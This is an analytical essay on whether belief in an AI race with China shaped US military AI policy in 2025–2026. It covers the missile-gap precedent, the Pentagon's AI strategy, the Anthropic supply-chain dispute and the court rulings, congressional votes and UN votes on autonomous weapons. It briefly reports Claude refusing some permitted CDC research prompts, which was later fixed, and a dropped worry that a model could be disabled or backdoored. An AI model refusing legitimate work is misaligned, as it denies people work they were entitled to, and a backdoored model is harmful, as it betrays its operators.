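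The missile gap scare followed almost at once. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 they cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the number of missiles ready for use at about four.

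| | Forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, about 1960 | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1961 | Up to 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 10 to 25 launchers by the new estimate, probably about 4 missiles |

In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the country fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, but American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal what they had seen. Kennedy may well have believed what he said. The 1958 estimate was about what Soviet factories could build, and in political speeches it easily became a forecast of what they would build. An official makes the same mistake today if she cites China's 2030 goal as though China had already reached it.

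The armed services' estimates of Soviet missile numbers suggest that the services' interests also played a part. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, generally gave the highest estimates. By 1961 the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funding, gave the lowest. The services used largely the same intelligence, so comparing their estimates comes close to testing for motivated reasoning. However, Air Force analysts may also have worried more because their bombers would be the first target.

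Better evidence corrected the belief in a missile gap. From August 1960, American satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supplied documents. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but the White House disowned the remark. That October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, described America's large nuclear advantage in a public speech.

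Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the estimate was corrected, which suggests that fear of the Soviet force was not the only reason to want them. McNamara, however, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. He had a reason to blame the intelligence instead of his own decisions, but his account is plausible because he had to order missiles years before he could know how many the Soviet Union would build.

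### Soviet weapons that Americans underestimated

Americans have also underestimated a rival's progress. In July 1949, American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August that year. It would have been wrong to dismiss warnings about the Soviet programme as a bid for a bigger budget.

In 1965 McNamara said he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to build a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. The Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 intercontinental missiles around 1970 and kept building. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American forecasts in the 1960s had repeatedly been too low. The earlier American build-up may have helped cause the Soviet one. If so, belief in a missile gap produced some of the danger that the believers had feared.

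An official therefore cannot correct for past errors by halving every estimate of Chinese strength, because halving an estimate that is already too low makes it less accurate, but she can ask what kind of evidence supports each one. The estimates of 1956 and 1958 relied heavily on guesses about what Soviet factories could produce, and photographs of airfields and launch sites were better evidence than any of those guesses.

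Symington and Kennedy said that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union when it was ahead, whereas most American officials now say that it is ahead in AI, and available test results support them. Chinese AI is also easier to examine than Soviet missiles were, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have published models that anyone can download.

Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez that a government can count a rival's planes and ships but has no good way to compare two sides' swarming algorithms, "Other than like, 'We'll fight them and find out'". A satellite could show how many drones China has on an airfield, but not whether they could choose targets on their own or would work with their communications jammed. If officials come to believe in a gap in autonomous weapons, that belief may last longer than belief in the missile gap did, because photographs could not disprove it.

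### Which parts of the belief hold up

The best-supported part of the belief in an AI race is that China is competing. Its government set out its aims in 2017, its armed forces buy AI, and its companies make models less than a year behind the best American ones. The claim that the United States leads in public models is nearly as well supported, although the size of its lead is disputed and no public evidence shows who leads in most military uses.

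The claim about the stakes is much more open. History supports Scharre and Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention, but it cannot rule out a new kind of AI that makes a short lead decisive. An official could reasonably find either side persuasive. It would be unreasonable to treat the outcome as certain, or to call the lead decisive when asking for money and temporary when defending the sale of chips to China.

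Data can inform the speed claim but not settle it, because two officials who agree on every figure about China could still make different value judgements and vote differently. A trial could show how many mistaken strikes another six months of testing a drone would prevent. Each official would still have to decide how many civilian deaths to accept in order to have the drone six months sooner, and how much danger to her own country's soldiers to accept in order to avoid those deaths.

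## Executive decisions on military AI, 2025-2026

Officials in the Trump administration made several major decisions about military AI in 2025 and 2026 while telling the public that the country was in an AI race. Each decision could have had several causes, and nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the race to determine which causes mattered.

### How a case study can test influence

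Studying one decision closely can still rule out some explanations. If officials began to talk about a race only after they had decided, the race was probably not their original reason. If they talked about it beforehand, it may have been, but a war or a cheap new technology might have led them to the same decision anyway. Researchers can also look for officials who believed in the race but chose differently, which would show that the belief alone was not enough.

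An AI strategy's description of a race can be weak evidence that belief in the race caused the strategy. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the belief is as likely to have caused a new strategy as to have served only to justify it. If 90 percent of strategies caused by the belief mention a race, and 80 percent of strategies with other causes do too, then finding a race mentioned in the new strategy should raise her estimate that the belief was the cause only from 50 to 53 percent.

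A private memo from before the decision could be much stronger evidence, for example one in which an official rejected a slower plan because of new intelligence about a Chinese programme. An analyst might start with a 50 percent estimate that the belief that an AI race must be won caused the decision. If she would expect to find such a memo 30 percent of the time when the belief was the cause and 3 percent of the time when it was not, finding one should raise her estimate to 91 percent.

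The public evidence about most of the administration's military AI decisions consists of published documents and testimony. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is an exception, because the lawsuits made internal emails and memos public.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the Department of War's AI strategy memo, Hegseth told the whole department that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future". He mentioned adversaries but did not name China, although a classified annex may have been more specific.

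| Subject | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| New models | Deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and make this a main criterion in buying them |
| Speed | Report monthly on seven "pace-setting" projects, and demonstrate each to users within six months |
| Barriers | Remove obstacles to fast fielding, including some in security approval, testing and certification |
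| Data | Justify any refusal of a data request from the Pentagon's AI office within seven days |
| Exercises | Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI |
| Suppliers' limits | Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days |

The seven projects have little in common except speed. One gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Another develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to executing a "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

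Hegseth applied one rule to all of them, that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend, but in a large bureaucracy the word can also mean agreement between offices. Hegseth may have been accepting some misbehaviour by AI systems, or telling officials not to wait for every office to agree.

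On either reading, Hegseth made the speed claim more plainly than Stanley, Michael or Meink did. But he did not estimate how much delay any safeguard caused, or distinguish between an office assistant that drafts a bad email and targeting software that picks the wrong building.

Belief in the race may have influenced the strategy. The administration had published its "Winning the Race" plan six months earlier, and Hegseth cited it. The race is an obvious reason for him to want new models within 30 days, but it does not explain as well his order to set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models. He justified that order by writing that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in the department, and he would presumably have wanted the benchmarks even if China had no AI.

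Impatience with bureaucracy could explain other parts. In a speech three days later, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", as quoted by Air University. An impatient new defence secretary might have said the same about buying any military equipment.

Senior officials in the Biden administration were reportedly blunt in private about keeping China from getting ahead, but the Pentagon put an office in charge of responsible AI in 2022 and updated its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. Officials could therefore believe in the race without sharing Hegseth's attitude to risk. The comparison is imperfect because AI models had improved enormously by 2026, and officials of either party might have become more impatient.

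### The autonomous warfare budget

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. The Pentagon requested $55 billion for the group for 2027, more than 240 times its 2026 budget.

The size of the request does not measure support for autonomous killing, because a remotely piloted drone may contain very little AI, and a drone that carries supplies or jams radios does not kill anyone. Some of the money is for lethal uses, however. According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst said at the May hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with the group's autonomous munitions at a pace its weapons policy "was not designed to contemplate".

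Recent wars could explain much of the increase without any belief in an AI race. Ukraine and Russia have used cheap drones in enormous numbers since 2022, which gave any armed force reason to want more drones. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when the group already had a budget for that fiscal year. It therefore can't explain why the Pentagon created the group, but it could have increased the demand for drones.

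Competition with China also came before the request. In August 2023, Biden's deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Her argument was about the size of China's forces more than its AI, so an official could accept it and still think that China was far behind in AI.

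The Air Force and Army's decision to accept risk in autonomy research hints that leading in AI was not the only aim. The decision would make sense if the department wanted many drones soon, but it would be odd if the main goal were to stay ahead in the technology, unless private companies filled the gap.

A researcher with access to the Pentagon's internal budget papers could trace how the request grew. The race explanation would gain a lot of support if officials raised the figure after an intelligence report on Chinese autonomous systems, but none if they raised it after commanders in the Middle East ran short of drones.

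### The autonomous weapons directive and its overseers

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

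Michael wanted to update the directive partly because of lessons from Iran and changes in technology. In examples reported by The Cipher Brief, he said the Pentagon wanted autonomous systems to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and hoped a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys.

Neither example depends on who leads in AI. The mines are a problem because of Iran. The interceptor needs autonomy because 90 seconds leaves little time for a person to decide, which would be true even if the Chinese missile contained no AI. Michael's case for revising the directive could therefore persuade an official who thought the AI race was a myth.

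Ernst asked whether the department had formally reviewed its rules in light of the group's growth. Michael agreed that the rules needed work but did not describe a review. He expected weapons with different risks to need different treatment, and he thought the policy should change more often than it has.

The text of a revised directive would be good evidence of officials' motives. Loosening the rules only for weapons that must react within seconds would suggest a military need. If officials also dropped reviews for drones that search an area for hours, when a person would have time to check each target, the more likely reason would be a wish to field weapons sooner. The existing waiver strengthens this inference because it already lets officials move quickly in an emergency without changing the directive.

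The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that as of February 2026 the office that oversees the military's use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A month earlier, Hegseth had told the department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff.

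The contrast suggests that oversight was a low priority, but a count from a single month cannot show who let the posts go empty. The office may have been short of staff before Hegseth arrived. Records of when each person joined and left would show whether it was. Three people can check far fewer systems than ten, so understaffing can weaken a safeguard even if no official argues against it.

### The break with Anthropic

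American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for Pentagon work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

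In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language for AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
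| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply chain risk |
| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page memo justifying the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Anthropic that the two sides are "very close" to agreement |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

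Michael objected to giving a private company any say in military operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that its officials would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

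Michael's worry about exceptions was reasonable, because a commander should not have to call a software company in the middle of a battle. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But Hegseth went beyond changing suppliers by also announcing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael was still defending the designation on CNBC on 20 November, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts. He repeated his complaint about Anthropic's limits on weapons development and battle management, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Those limits would be a serious handicap, but by Lin's account Anthropic had agreed during the talks to drop most of its restrictions, and the deadlock was over two uses.

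### Party, race or refusal

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or an AI race when they announced the ban. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The passages Lin quotes from Michael's memo are about losing control of the software and about the company's "hostile" behaviour in the press.

The Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, before Hegseth put the phrase into a strategy about winning an AI race. The strategy therefore cannot have prompted the request, although the same beliefs could have motivated both.

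Trump's words are direct evidence of political hostility, and such evidence is rare in this subject, but they do not prove that the hostility caused the ban. Michael told senators that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was the one that refused, and Trump also considered it left-wing, so a researcher cannot separate the effects of the refusal and the politics from this single case. If a supplier on good terms with Trump refused the same conditions and Hegseth merely ended its contract, politics would look more important in Anthropic's case.

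The threats Hegseth made at a meeting on 24 February also fit poorly with a fear of Anthropic's technology. He said he might designate the company a supply chain risk, which would imply that Claude was dangerous. But he said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence, and that would imply that Claude was indispensable. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not call it unsafe. Both threats make sense as ways to make a supplier accept a contract.

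Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had planned. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to a leaked memo described by TechNews (2026). The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using them. Staff had used Claude for intelligence work and for operations against Iran until about a week before that, according to people quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

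Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. The department spent months removing it, even though it was in a hurry to adopt AI and its staff already knew how to use Claude. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the studies of local officials and West Point cadets, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were "not just plug and play". This supports the argument that adopting AI takes longer than inventing it.

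### Two courts, two accounts of the motive

Lin had temporarily blocked the designation in March, as reported in CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It also did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it.

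Hegseth had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend it. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

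The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusion about the law before her. They held that the statute in their own case did not require malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse a task during an operation. Claude had already refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the commercial version, a problem Anthropic later fixed.

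The judges also disagreed with Lin about why Hegseth had acted. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found "no causal connection" between it and Anthropic's public statements. Neither their explanation nor Lin's was about beating China. The judges and Lin could not agree on an official's motive, even though courts can demand documents that few researchers ever see.

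Party does not fully explain the split on the Washington court. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that Trump nominated both judges in the majority, but a Republican president also nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full court to reconsider. Their argument relies on Hegseth having announced the designation four days before he formally made it. They called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

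Announcing a decision before finishing the paperwork does not by itself show that the reasons were false. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February what would trigger the designation, and he kept to it. The timing casts more doubt on the warning in Michael's memo of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or hide a backdoor in it. Hegseth had not raised that danger at the meeting, and the government later stopped pressing it. Unlike the complaint about contract terms, it looks like a later addition.

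The appeals court's reasoning could also affect companies that are not in a dispute with the administration. Any developer that trains its own model can manipulate it to some degree, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers worry that the government could use the ruling against other contractors it dislikes. Companies that might otherwise limit military uses of their models may decide it is safer not to.

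On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but Lin's ruling against the broader ban remains in place, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

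Congress may change the law first. A spectator at a July hearing in Lin's court wrote in *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) that language in the defence appropriation bill would stop officials from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

### Race arguments against the ban

The former officials also warned that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the country competes with China. Like Slotkin at the May hearing, they cited the AI race as a reason not to exclude Anthropic.

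The best-known signatories, including the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served under Democratic presidents and may have welcomed an argument against Trump. But Sullivan believed in the competition before this dispute. In September 2022, while working for Biden, he said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

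In his strategy, Hegseth had ordered the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of release and to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. The first order gave officials a reason to keep Anthropic's Claude, but they could not do so without breaking the second. If the only aim had been to have the most capable models, keeping Claude would have been the safer choice.

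Someone who believed the AI race must be won could still have supported the ban. NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban* reports that OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, and that Google and Microsoft followed within months. If their models were nearly as good as Anthropic's, the Pentagon might have given up a little quality for fewer restrictions. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse the replacements were at particular military tasks, which tests could measure.

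The White House made a different deal for the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally overruled the Pentagon's designation for the agency's contract, according to news reports that The Cipher Brief describes. The revised contract left out the "any lawful use" language and limited the use of Anthropic's tools to process data about Americans.

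Wiles's reasons are not public, but the NSA's need for Anthropic's Mythos model in cyber defence may plausibly have persuaded her. If it did, a belief in the stakes of the competition led the White House to accept more limits on AI. That would be a counterexample to the assumption that officials who care most about winning always want the fewest safeguards.

### Selling chips to a rival

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Both administrations said they wanted the United States to lead in AI.

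Michael told senators that the White House had settled on chips "two versions behind" the newest in the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The government's share of the proceeds and Nvidia's interest in a huge market are other possible motives, and neither requires any belief about a race.

Supporters of the sales and opponents such as Slotkin and Mast make different predictions about timing. Extra chips help Chinese AI companies as soon as they arrive, while any damage to China's chip industry would take years to appear. If the sales brought Chinese AI forward by three months but delayed competitive Chinese chips by two years, an official who expected a long competition might accept them. But if the Chinese government supported its own chipmakers regardless, the delay would be close to zero and the sales would only help China.

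An official who thinks AI could give one side a decisive advantage within two years should oppose the sales even if the White House is right about the chip industry, because the benefit would come too late.

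## Votes in Congress and at the United Nations

Votes are usually better evidence of a politician's priorities than speeches, but each vote accepts or rejects a whole text. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, voted against a defence bill that contained his own provision on human responsibility for autonomous weapons. He objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion price and to the way Trump had gone to war with Iran, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Kelly supported limits on military AI, so it would be a mistake to count his vote as opposition to them.

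### Two defence bills

Each year Congress writes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and spending limits for the Pentagon. The act for 2026 shows that a party-line vote may have little to do with AI. The House passed its first version by 231 to 196 in September 2025, with few Democrats in favour. Three months later, after negotiators had settled disputes mostly unrelated to AI, the House passed the compromise with the Senate by 312 to 112, with more than 100 Democrats in favour. The final act ordered the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek out of its systems, a supplier rule that caused little argument between the parties.

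The 2027 bill divided the parties more sharply as it moved through Congress.

| Vote in 2026 | For–against | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services Committee, 4 June | 44–12 | All Republicans in favour; all 12 opponents were Democrats |
| Senate Armed Services Committee, June | 18–9 | At least four members from the Democratic side in favour |
| Senate, whether to begin debate, 14 July | 50–46 (60 needed) | Democrats against |
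| Full House, 22 July | 219–206 or 216–212 | Six Democrats in favour, seven Republicans against |

Reports of the last vote differ. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the first count, and Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, gives the second. On either count, about 97 percent of each party's members voted with their party's majority.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, supported the bill in committee, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Seven weeks later he was not among the six Democrats who voted for it on the House floor. Both versions would have created a programme for reporting failures of military AI, so we can't infer his view of that programme from his change of position. Democrats objected mainly to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran.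 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, gave the same two reasons for refusing to begin debate.

Planned spending bills will also make future votes hard to interpret. The administration put $53.6 billion for its "Drone Dominance" initiative in a separate $350 billion package that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The package also included money for missile defence and F-35 fighter jets, so a Democrat who voted against it might still want more drones.

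### What the Senate committee agreed on

The text of the Senate committee's bill shows more about AI than the votes on it do. Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced a bill on military AI on 8 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the committee's Republican majority accepted most of their bill within days.

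| Subject | Committee's text | What some Democrats also proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | A ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets |
| Autonomous weapons | Operators must be able to supervise and stop them, and the weapons must keep records of how they selected targets | A ban on autonomous killing without human authorization |
| Domestic surveillance | Protections in more general terms | More specific limits |

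The nuclear rule had support from both parties before this bill. Three Democrats and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck, had sought a similar ban in 2023. On autonomous weapons, the committee's text would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and add testing requirements. It would not ban weapons that kill without a person's approval, and it directed the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

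The timing is some evidence that Republican senators were not simply following the president. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to revise its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. A week later, most of the committee's Republicans voted to put the existing directive's main safeguards into law, where the Pentagon could not remove them by itself.

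They may have given up little by doing so. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never had a clear definition, and the committee's additions would still let the Pentagon build many kinds of autonomous weapon. Republicans may also have accepted the language to win Democratic votes for the bill. The text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check the weapons, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and a senator could vote for the safeguard in one bill and still vote for the cut in another.

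The committee also voted to let the Pentagon create a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. By early December, support for the command in Congress looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. A member might want as many autonomous weapons as the Pentagon can buy but still oppose a new four-star headquarters because it would take money and staff from the existing services.

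The most relevant proposal on suppliers is the clause in the separate defence spending bill that would protect companies in Anthropic's position. A recorded vote on that clause alone would be useful because members would have to decide whether the Pentagon should be free to punish a supplier for setting limits.

The next Congress will allow a comparison between Republican and Democratic control. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed and Smith are in line to lead the two armed services committees from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both parties will presumably still talk about beating China, so if Reed's committee adopts the stricter limits that other Democrats proposed, party control will look important. If it keeps roughly the text that Republicans accepted in 2026, the parties may be closer on military AI than their votes on whole bills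 suggest.

### When the race argument lost

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting to keep it. The moratorium had begun as a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but by the time of the vote had become a condition for receiving some federal money. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it, partly because she wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians from misuse of AI.

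The race argument therefore failed to keep Republicans united, even though a Republican president had made winning the race official policy. But the tally makes the defeat look larger than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he would lose. Later in 2025, supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the 2026 defence bill. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

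Many of the 99 senators may have believed that the United States must win an AI race and still thought that protecting children or preserving their states' powers mattered more. They were also voting on civilian AI. States do not regulate the Pentagon's weapons, so a senator could reject Cruz's argument in this vote and still accept it for military drones.

Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill to pause advanced AI development is better evidence of his own views than of the Senate's. Any senator can introduce a bill, and the others do not have to take a position unless it comes to a vote.

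### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Votes in the UN General Assembly are easier to interpret than votes on a defence bill, because each resolution covers one subject. But the resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one and keep building the weapons it is worried about.

The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, to which all member states belong, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The counts below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

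| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2025 | Completed elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
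| 2026 | Negotiations on an agreement | 163–5–9 | – | Against | Abstained | Against |

The United States changed sides on these resolutions after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, while China and Russia kept their positions. The political scientist Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Excélsior, in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, that China's ambiguity is calculated, because it says it favours binding rules "when conditions have matured". Since 2025, the United States has opposed the resolutions more firmly than China, its main rival, has.

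A country can change its vote without a change of government. India opposed the resolution in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and abstained in 2024. By 2025 it was no longer among the opponents or abstainers. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and then voted against, with Benjamin Netanyahu as prime minister throughout.

The wording of the resolutions also became more demanding. In 2024 the Assembly asked for informal talks, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In 2025 it called for work to complete the elements of an agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A second Biden administration might have found the 2025 wording harder to support. Israel's switch in the same year makes it more plausible that the wording affected how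 states voted.

### How American allies voted

Most American allies have kept supporting the resolutions. In December 2025, Poland and Türkiye were the only NATO members besides the United States to oppose or abstain, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026, France was among 50 countries that said establishing human control over the use of force was urgent.

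In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. All six had reason to fear Russia, which may have influenced their votes, and their officials might have wanted to keep every weapon available. However, Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, were not among the abstainers, and a year later only Poland still abstained, although Russia had not become less threatening.

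Japan and South Korea are both closer to Chinese forces than the United States is, yet neither voted no or abstained in 2024 or 2025. A government can be very worried about China and still not object to talks on autonomous weapons, which casts doubt on the idea that fear of China drives opposition to limits.

### Two other resolutions on military AI

A second resolution deals with military AI in general. The Biden administration voted for it in 2024, and the Trump administration voted against it in 2025, when it passed by 167 to 5. Its main practical effect was to arrange a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, so the change in the American vote is harder to explain by stronger demands in the resolution. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "centralised control over a critical technology" and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty, according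 to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. They also said it would stifle innovation. Someone who wants to beat China might make these arguments, but so might someone who dislikes regulation or the UN.

The administration's general attitude to the UN probably explains some of the change, since the US vote also shifted on an issue unrelated to AI. The United States abstained on a resolution about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, and voted against the corresponding resolution in 2025.

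The third resolution, new in 2025, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The three Western governments had already said publicly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably weren't voting to let AI launch missiles. The resolution covered whole command and communications systems, not only the launch decision, and nuclear powers may not want the Assembly to set any rules for their arsenals.

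### From a vote to a two-year process

The Assembly can only urge governments to negotiate. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. American opposition to binding rules there began before Trump's second term. An earlier article by the Arms Control Association blamed Russian and American opposition for the deadlock.

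In October 2026 the Trump administration proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted a one-year process. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that member states, at a conference in Geneva in November, decided to draw up an agreement within two years and left open whether it would be binding.

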